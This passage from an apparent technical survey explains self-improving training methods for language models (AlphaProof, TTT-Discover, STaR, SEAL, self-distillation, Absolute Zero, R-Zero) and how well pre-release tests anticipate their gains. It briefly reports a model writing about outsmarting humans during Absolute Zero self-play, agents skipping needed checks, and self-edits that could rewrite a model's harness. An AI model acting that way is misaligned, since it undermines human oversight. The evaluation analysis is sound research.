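Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns from this kind of reward. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. A network with three billion weights suggests the next step and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search program uses both to explore many possible proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips). The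 training used about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had produced by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language.

If a long search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof continues training on variants of it. A language model writes a large set of these, including simpler and more general versions. For a formula to be proved for every whole number, one variant might cover only even numbers, and another might replace the formula with a weaker inequality. AlphaProof tries to prove the variants, Lean checks the attempts, and the network learns from the results, which can help it prove the original problem. This training doesn't require known answers, and Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so a mistake gets no reward even if many attempts make it.

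At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of this training, far longer than contestants get. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. No AI system had reached medal level before.

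AlphaProof had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, also helped by suggesting hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the remaining candidates.

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on earlier Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students.

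| Average computing per problem | Method | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search with fixed weights | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search with fixed weights | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of changing the weights. The last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search, and a 360-fold increase in computing had already improved the search results by more than 10 percentage points. Hubert and colleagues say that the training often finds proofs that a longer search would not. This is plausible, but a search that used as much computing as the training would have been a fairer comparison.

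### Looking for one excellent answer

AlphaProof trains on variants that have a yes-or-no outcome. TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains directly on the problem it has to solve, and it works on problems whose answers vary in quality by degree. It trains a LoRA adapter on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and a full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score, because developers usually want a model that performs well every time. But a model needs to succeed only once to set a record. Suppose the record is 1.0. A model that scores 0.2 on 99 attempts and 1.1 on the hundredth beats it, even though its average is far lower than that of a model that scores 0.9 every time.

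TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β controls how strongly the best answers dominate. This amounts to maximising the average score when β is close to zero, while only the best answer counts when β is very large. For four answers that score 0, 2, 2 and 3, training on the average would discourage the first answer and encourage the other three, with weights of −1.75, +0.25, +0.25 and +1.25. With β at 2, the weights are −0.99, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.14, so training encourages only the best answer and discourages even the two fairly good ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed value of β that worked well across tasks, so the system adjusts it during training. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, choosing those that led to the best single result rather than the best average.

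The system attempted problems in four fields. The best-known problem is Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where the aim is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. The model writes programs that search for good splits, and each result proves an upper limit on a mathematical constant. The other tasks are writing fast code for graphics chips, solving AtCoder programming contest problems, and removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

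| Task | Best earlier result | Frozen model, 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul code on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
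| TriMul code on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA-Decode code on an MI300X chip, microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher is better) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell noise removal, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

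TTT-Discover set records on most of these tasks. It fell short of the record on the second inequality, did not beat the best human code for MLA-Decode, and only matched the known results on a further task, packing circles into a square. Some of the records are tiny improvements, and the training was not always essential. The frozen model beat the old record on Erdős' problem without it. A search system called OpenEvolve, using the same frozen model, scored 0.70 on the noise-removal task, almost as much as TTT-Discover.

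The reviewers of the results also qualified their praise. The organisers of the TriMul competition found that the winning code used a strategy similar to the best human entry's but carried it out more thoroughly. The biologist who reviewed the noise-removal method cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

Later papers differ on how much training is worthwhile. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two steps were best for another set of graphics-chip tasks, where nearly every attempt earns an informative score. More training made the answers too uniform. But its runs used only 320 attempts and did not use TTT-Discover's special objective. It also criticises TTT-Discover for not giving the frozen model the same amount of computing. The frozen model did get the same number of attempts, but the gradient steps required extra computing. *CURIO*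 (2026), a more recent discovery system that uses TTT-Discover as a baseline, treats search and weight updates as complementary.

### What a test of the starting checkpoint would have shown

How well a test before release anticipates the effect of majority-vote training depends on whether the tester scores single answers or the most common of many answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers were right on 46.7% of MATH-500. Wilson and colleagues note that taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 66.4%. After training, the model got 83.4% with single answers, so a tester who used voting would have anticipated about half of the gain. For a model that trained until it collapsed, both tests would have greatly overestimated the final accuracy.

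A short training run may be more informative than either. He and colleagues trained seven models with majority-vote labels and recorded the step at which the share of correct rewards fell below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and the step count predicted those gains better than pass@k did. The run used less than a fifth of the computing needed for the full training. The researchers say that it needs no answer key, but this seems to conflict with their definition, because checking which rewards are correct requires the true answers. Seven models are also too few to establish a general rule.

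AlphaProof solved about 15 percentage points fewer of the past Olympiad problems with a 12-hour search and fixed weights than with the longest training. Training for 50 TPU days per problem closed most of that gap. A tester would at least have known what kind of problem to expect and could have run the same training, which would have taken 50 to 500 TPU days per problem.

TTT-Discover provides the most mixed evidence. On Erdős' problem, 25,600 attempts with the frozen model would have shown that it could beat the record. On TriMul, the same number of attempts produced H100 code slower than the fifth-best human entry, which would have given no sign that one training run could take the model to first place.

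A better harness would have helped the tester a lot on TriMul. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the frozen model build on its earlier solutions, its best time fell to 2,061 microseconds, which would have taken second place. Training without reusing solutions barely helped, reaching 5,274 microseconds, while training with reuse reached 1,203 in that experiment. The training objective mattered just as much. With the standard average-score objective, training with reuse reached only 1,986 microseconds, so a tester who used that objective would have concluded that training added very little.

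TTT-Discover costs about $500 a run, so a developer could afford to try it on many problems before releasing a model. But the developer would have to choose the problems in advance, and each one would need a program to score the answers.

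## Models that write their own training examples

In some methods, the model writes the text it then trains on, such as worked solutions, restatements of a document or corrections to its own attempts. These methods still rely on outside material, usually an answer key, a document or an error message. How much the model can learn depends largely on what that material contains.

### Keeping the reasoning that worked

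An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). They wanted a model to learn to reason its way to answers, but their questions came with only the correct answers and no explanations. They put a few worked examples in the prompt of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and had it write out its reasoning for each question. They threw away the reasoning that led to wrong answers, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model.

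This loop stalls once the model cannot solve any of the remaining questions. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model wrote reasoning that led to it. For example, in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, they marked "grocery cart" as correct. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the model trained as if it had found the answer unaided.

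On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. The results on addition would have surprised a tester more. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. After one round of training it solved 32% of them, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits.

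The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. The method also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A model that guesses on five-choice questions will be right about a fifth of the time, and the filter cannot distinguish these correct guesses from real solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, reports that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

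### SEAL learns what to train on

In STaR, people decided what the training examples would look like. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to make some of those decisions. Their system, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit" containing training text, training settings or both. An inner step fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. An outer step uses reinforcement learning to reward the self-edits that improved the model's later performance, so the model learns to write better ones.

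Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. The model might write that work began in about 1924 and that nobody could drive across the bridge in 1930. The inner step trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and these statements. The adapted model then answers questions about the bridge without seeing the passage, and its accuracy is the self-edit's score.

For the outer step, the team took 50 passages from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers, and had the model write five self-edits for each. They kept the best of each five and fine-tuned the original model to write self-edits like those 50. Then they repeated the process once with new passages. They had first tried more standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable. The adapters are used only to score the self-edits, so the model mainly gains skill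 at writing study material from this stage, which it can then apply to a new passage that comes without questions.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on 974 questions about 200 new passages, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The model learned each passage separately in one version of the test and all 200 together in the other.

| Training text | Score, one passage at a time | Score, 200 passages together |
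|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and statements by the original Qwen model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and statements by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, although the passage contained all the facts. Restating the facts in several ways made them much easier to learn. With single passages, these restatements produced about half of SEAL's gain over the untrained model, and reinforcement learning produced the other half. A tester who had tried only restatements, without reinforcement learning, would therefore have seen about half of the improvement. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's statements in this single-passage version was only about seven questions out of 974, but it is notable because GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model.

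SEAL's other experiment used ARC puzzles and a Llama model with one billion weights. In each self-edit, the model only chose settings for the test-time training that Akyürek and colleagues had designed, such as which transformations to apply, how large the gradient steps should be and how many times to go through the data. It wrote no new text. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 72.5% of them led to a correct answer. Without reinforcement learning, 20% did. The model solved none of the puzzles when it had only the examples in its prompt.

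These percentages are weak evidence of performance on ARC in general, because the team selected puzzles that the training could solve when configured well. Settings that people had picked by hand solved all eight. SEAL therefore learned to approximate settings that people had already found, which is useful for automation but does not extend what the training can do.

### The cost of self-edits, and what the model forgets

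Scoring a self-edit means fine-tuning a model and then testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The team tested every self-edit three times, so each round of the SQuAD experiment needed 750 trials and took about six hours on two NVIDIA H100 chips. That is a small amount of computing for a developer, but scoring is far slower than in most reinforcement learning, where checking an answer may only require comparing two strings of text.

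A more basic problem is catastrophic forgetting, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks when a model trains on new data. Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn passages one after another, keeping each update, and retested it on the earlier passages after every step. Its accuracy on these gradually declined but did not collapse. They had not trained the model to retain what it had learned, and they suggest the reward could penalise forgetting.

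SEAL's reinforcement learning also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write these questions too, which would bring SEAL closer to systems that set their own tasks. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the model's harness. So far, SEAL and this follow-up have limited self-edits to training data and settings, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that changes its weights directly, without gradients.

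### Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a demonstration, which is a good answer to the question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives it either feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, or a successful attempt at the same problem.

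The student first writes an answer without the extra information. The teacher does not write a new one. It goes through the student's answer token by token and calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the extra information. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If p is the student's set of probabilities at position t and q is the teacher's, the loss is

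L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

The inner sum runs over every token v that could come next. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The loss adds up these divergences over the whole answer. The gradient step changes only the student, because otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the extra information.

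For example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the only mistake is the "+ 1". Suppose that, after "n", the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher, which has the feedback, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Where the feedback makes no difference, such as at the word "range", the loss is close to zero. The gradient step therefore makes "+ 1" less likely and barely changes most of the answer.

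Ordinary reinforcement learning would give every token in a failed answer the same penalty, including the correct ones. Self-distillation can also learn when every attempt at a problem fails, as long as the feedback helps the model identify the mistake.

### New skills gained and old skills lost

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, medical questions, and choosing the right call to a software tool. They also tracked its average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5% before this training.

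| Task | New skill before training | New skill, ordinary fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | General benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning | General benchmarks, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. After ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, while self-distillation reduced it only to 66.8%. When the team trained one model on all three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined soon after training moved to the next task.

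Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the student's own answers. A demonstration may use wording or a style of reasoning that the model would never have produced, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate these too. The teacher mostly answers in the model's usual style, with changes prompted by the demonstration. In one test, the team trained a reasoning model on medical answers that included no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

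The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it requires a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On chemistry, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model but seven points better with a 14-billion-weight model. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The team found it hard to turn a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does.

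A much larger comparison, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim about forgetting but not the claim about learning. It reports 1,200 self-distillation experiments with two models and five tasks. Most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. But ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest score on the new task in almost every case. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry and tool use, the same model and two of the same tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues had used.

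Some of the tasks that Zuin's team added contradict what a model already does, such as arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written as 10. On these tasks, self-distillation scored a median of eight points higher when the teacher rather than the student wrote the answers, probably because the student's own answers rarely contained the new behaviour. A developer who wants to keep a useful general model should care about forgetting, but somebody who wants a single dangerous skill may not, so ordinary fine-tuning could give a tester a better idea of how much that skill can improve.

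A fixed teacher cannot benefit from what the student has learned, but if the teacher copies every update, the student's errors can feed back into its own training, much as wrong majority-vote labels do. Hübotter and colleagues found that training with an exact copy of the student as the teacher eventually broke down, with a best accuracy of 36.1%, compared with about 50% when the teacher changed slowly. In Zuin and colleagues' tests on Qwen with a teacher that wrote the answers, the fastest-changing teacher left the model no better than before training, and sometimes worse.

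### Gains that did not carry over to new problems

Hübotter and colleagues reported that their method raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, from 27.9% to 48.8%. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 41.2%. The model trained with their method lost only about one point on average on other benchmarks.

However, the model had trained on the same problems that the team used to measure its progress. The team had held back half of each problem's test cases but no whole problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside. Qwen3-8B still improved by 18.4 points on the problems it had trained on, even when scored only on unseen test cases. Its accuracy on new problems fell by 2.5 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7. Two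 other models showed the same pattern, and one lost 9.9 points on new problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also found more forgetting than the original study had. Training on chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% from reinforcement learning. But the model's materials science score fell from 59.0% to 36.0%. An operator who tested only general knowledge and the new skill could easily miss such a loss in a neighbouring field.

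One likely cause is what *DemoPSD* (2026) calls privileged information leakage. At some positions, such as the final number in a calculation, the teacher's probabilities depend on having seen the solution. A student that copies those probabilities learns the answer to that problem without learning how to find it. According to a review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), complete solutions are the easiest extra information to obtain but the least useful, while a critique of the student's particular mistake helps.

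### Where the new information comes from

Some self-distillation adds no new information. Qwen3 models have a switch for "thinking", which means writing out long reasoning before they answer. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher has thinking switched on and sees a worked solution, while the student has thinking switched off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied both of the teacher's conditions and tested the student, with its thinking still off, on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

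| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3% |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 33.1% |
| Thinking on, solution to a different problem | 33.2% |
| Thinking on, no solution | 44.6% |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 19.5% |

The student improved only when the teacher's thinking mode was on, and giving the teacher the correct solution either made no difference or hurt. In effect, the model learned to think with thinking mode off. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen3, which they call "reasoning arbitrage". A tester could have anticipated the whole gain by turning on thinking mode in the original Qwen3-8B, which scored 63.1% that way, more than any trained student scored with it off.

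Learning from documents is different, because the facts may not be in the original weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. At first it could not answer any of their questions. After self-distillation it answered 89% with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. The self-distilled model also answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025. Training on the articles alone gave 9% on the direct questions and 7% on the indirect ones.

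Some of this training material came from other models. GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the questions and answers, and the teacher received both the article and the answer. When the teacher received only the article, the student's score fell from 89% to 75%. GPT-4o also wrote the demonstrations for the chemistry task. The "self" in self-distillation therefore means that the model is its own teacher, but the information can still come from a more capable model.

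Testers can't know which documents a model will study after release, but they can put a sample document in the prompt and see what the model does with it. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the original model the right article, it answered 91% of the questions in full detail, almost the same as after self-distillation. For SEAL, such a test would have overestimated what the model learned, and so been too pessimistic about safety. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could easily understand in its prompt, yet it answered fewer than half of the questions after training on them. An open-book test therefore seems a reasonable upper estimate for plain facts. This is less certain for agents that gather experience over many tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that keeping past experience saves agents from repeating exploration, but can also lead them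 to skip checks the current task needs.

For skills, an open-book test can miss a great deal. Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation on single programming problems, updating the model after each batch of attempts. Overfitting does no harm here, because the aim is to solve that one problem. On nine very hard problems, self-distillation found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the original model and 35.6% for a model that kept earlier feedback in its prompt.

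Only self-distillation solved one of these problems, and it took 321 attempts. All the outside information came from the program that ran the code, mostly as error messages and failed tests. Giving the original model a single round of that feedback would have revealed almost nothing, because its accuracy with the feedback was zero on 78% of the hard problems. The useful information built up over many failures, and each batch of feedback depended on what the partly trained model had just tried.

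## Self-play in which the model sets its own tasks

The methods so far depend on somebody supplying problems or documents. Self-play removes much of that dependence by giving a model, or two copies of it, two roles. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning usually trains both. As the solver improves, easy tasks no longer earn the proposer much reward, so it has to write harder ones, which produces a self-generated curriculum.

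Self-play comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. A language model that invents its own mathematics questions has no such rules, so its designers need another way to score the answers. They also have to keep the tasks neither too easy nor too hard, because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others.

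### Absolute Zero: tasks that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with scoring by restricting the tasks to short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For example, it might see a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, along with the input [1, 2, 3, 4], and have to work out that the output is 6.

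| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3, 4] | The output | Compares it with the true output, 6 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 6 | An input that gives 6 | Runs the program on the suggested input, so [6] is also correct |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the new program on all the pairs, including hidden ones such as [8, 3] and 8 |

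For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer never has to know the answer to its own task. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and the description. Python also filters out programs that crash, use packages that could damage the computer's files, or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The model built up a stock of tasks from there. Each prompt for a new deduction or abduction task includes a few old ones and an instruction to write something different.

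One model plays both roles. As solver, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it gets a reward that depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver fails every time earns nothing, because it may be impossible. Among the other tasks, the hardest earn the most.

### What Absolute Zero gained

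Zhao and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Overall score before | Overall score after | Change in coding, points | Change in mathematics, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 |
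| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | +3.2 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 |

Among the Coder models, larger models gained more, although all three started from fairly similar scores. On tasks like those in training, the smallest seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the other two continued to improve. The mathematics results are more surprising, because the models had practised only on code. An operator who retested only coding after this training would have missed most of the change.

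Two comparisons make the result look less dramatic. The trained Coder model with seven billion weights beat the best earlier model of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points, but Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero reached 46.8 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 48.6, so training on curated problems still gave a higher score than training on self-generated ones. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 46.7, so testing that version would have given a very good estimate of the average score that self-play would reach.

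It is also unclear how much training the proposer helps. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model still scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method. Dropping every task type except deduction hurt more, lowering the score to 43.3. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on varied tasks with reliable answers, and rather little from learning which tasks to set.

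Zhao and colleagues also describe what they call an "uh-oh moment", when the Llama model wrote, while solving a task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages of this kind and conclude that such self-play still needs human oversight. A few odd passages from a weak model are poor evidence about its behaviour, but nobody had put such material into the curriculum, and a test of the starting checkpoint would not have covered it.

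### R-Zero: questions that split the solver's vote

Most subjects have no equivalent of the Python interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one in *R-Zero*. They make two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. In each round, they train the challenger for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. They keep a question for training if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, which becomes the question's label. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps.

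The challenger's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one:

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The system then subtracts a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch. Without the penalty, the two formulas give quite different rewards for the same rate.

| Rate (s for Absolute Zero, p for R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
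| 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver only occasionally solves, while R-Zero gives it for questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's choice with the variance of a right-or-wrong score, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Earlier theoretical work ties this variance to how much a learner can gain from a task. The variance is 1/4 when p is 1/2 and only 7/64 when p is 1/8 or 7/8.

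A more important difference, not shown in the table, is that s measures correctness and p measures agreement. Suppose the solver answers a question eight times and is right once. If the seven wrong answers are all different, p is 1/8 and R-Zero's challenger gets a reward of 1/4. If four of the wrong answers agree, p is 1/2 and the challenger gets the full reward of 1. The question also passes the filter, and the solver then trains towards that wrong answer. In Absolute Zero, a task with one correct attempt in eight earns 7/8 whether or not the wrong answers agree, and Python always supplies the right label.

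Other researchers have criticised this reward for different reasons. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that it measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would teach the solver to use a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

### Three good rounds, then a decline

R-Zero works at first. Over three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion weights) and by 5.5 for the eight-billion version. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. Huang and colleagues' main results table gives slightly different averages, which put the Qwen gains at 7.4 and 5.1. As with Absolute Zero, an untrained proposer produced part of the gain, about a third for the smaller Qwen model and two thirds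 for the larger, based on the figures in that table.

The gains then stopped. Huang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 42.6 before training, through a fourth round. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles, and they used Gemini to estimate how many majority-vote labels were right.

| Round | Two copies, mathematics score | Two copies, correct labels | One shared model, mathematics score | One shared model, correct labels |
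|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The shared model's performance had already declined by the second, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a model which writes its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers to them. Absolute Zero also uses one model to write and solve tasks, but it gets its labels by running Python, so they do not get worse as the tasks get harder.

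Label errors, which also seem to explain the collapse under majority-vote labels on fixed sets of questions, are probably only part of the reason for the decline. The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. The four-billion model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. If bad labels alone caused the decline, the smaller model should have kept improving for longer. Larger models improved for more rounds, but models of every size tested eventually got worse.

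A temporary gain can still be useful. Huang and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter model's final score was 2.35 points higher when a few rounds of R-Zero came before training on human-labelled problems. A tester who had trained the model only on the labelled problems would have underestimated that score by the same amount.

### Questions that only look different

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) offers another explanation for the decline. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. One question might be about a farm where chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and another about a car park where motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The two questions share few words but have the same solution (six of the first kind and four of the second). The challenger can also repeat a question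 from an earlier round without penalty.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of questions that were essentially repeats rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for repetition went down. When they continued R-Zero to a fifth round, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started. The eight-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and was still about four points higher than before training.

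In their own system, a coding model translates each question into a small program with neutral variable names, so the farm and car park questions become nearly the same code. The system compares these programs instead of the wording, and it keeps a memory of all earlier rounds. The solver also practises some old questions again to limit forgetting. With these changes, the four-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6, and the eight-billion-parameter model reached 56.5. Removing the memory-based part lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the program comparison lowered it by 2.1.

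The questions got harder over the five rounds. The untrained model answered 47.5% of the first round's questions correctly and 39.0% of the fifth round's. But 53% of the new questions were still repeats at the end, so the improved system often failed to invent a new kind of problem. Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds, so we don't know whether more would have helped.

### Documents, human examples and other outside help

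A common response to these problems is to add outside material to the loop. In *SPICE* (2025), one model writes a question from a web document as the challenger, then answers it without the document. New documents bring in new subjects, and the challenger can take the answer from the text rather than from a vote. R-Few guides the challenger with a few examples written by people. DARC combines documents with explicit difficulty targets, and its teacher is given the document when it labels the answers.

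In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare these systems with their own, DiagEvo, on the same starting models. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

| System | Outside help | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | | 41.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | None | 47.9 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
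| SPICE | Web documents | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| R-Few | A few human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 | No result |
| DARC | Documents and difficulty targets | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 |
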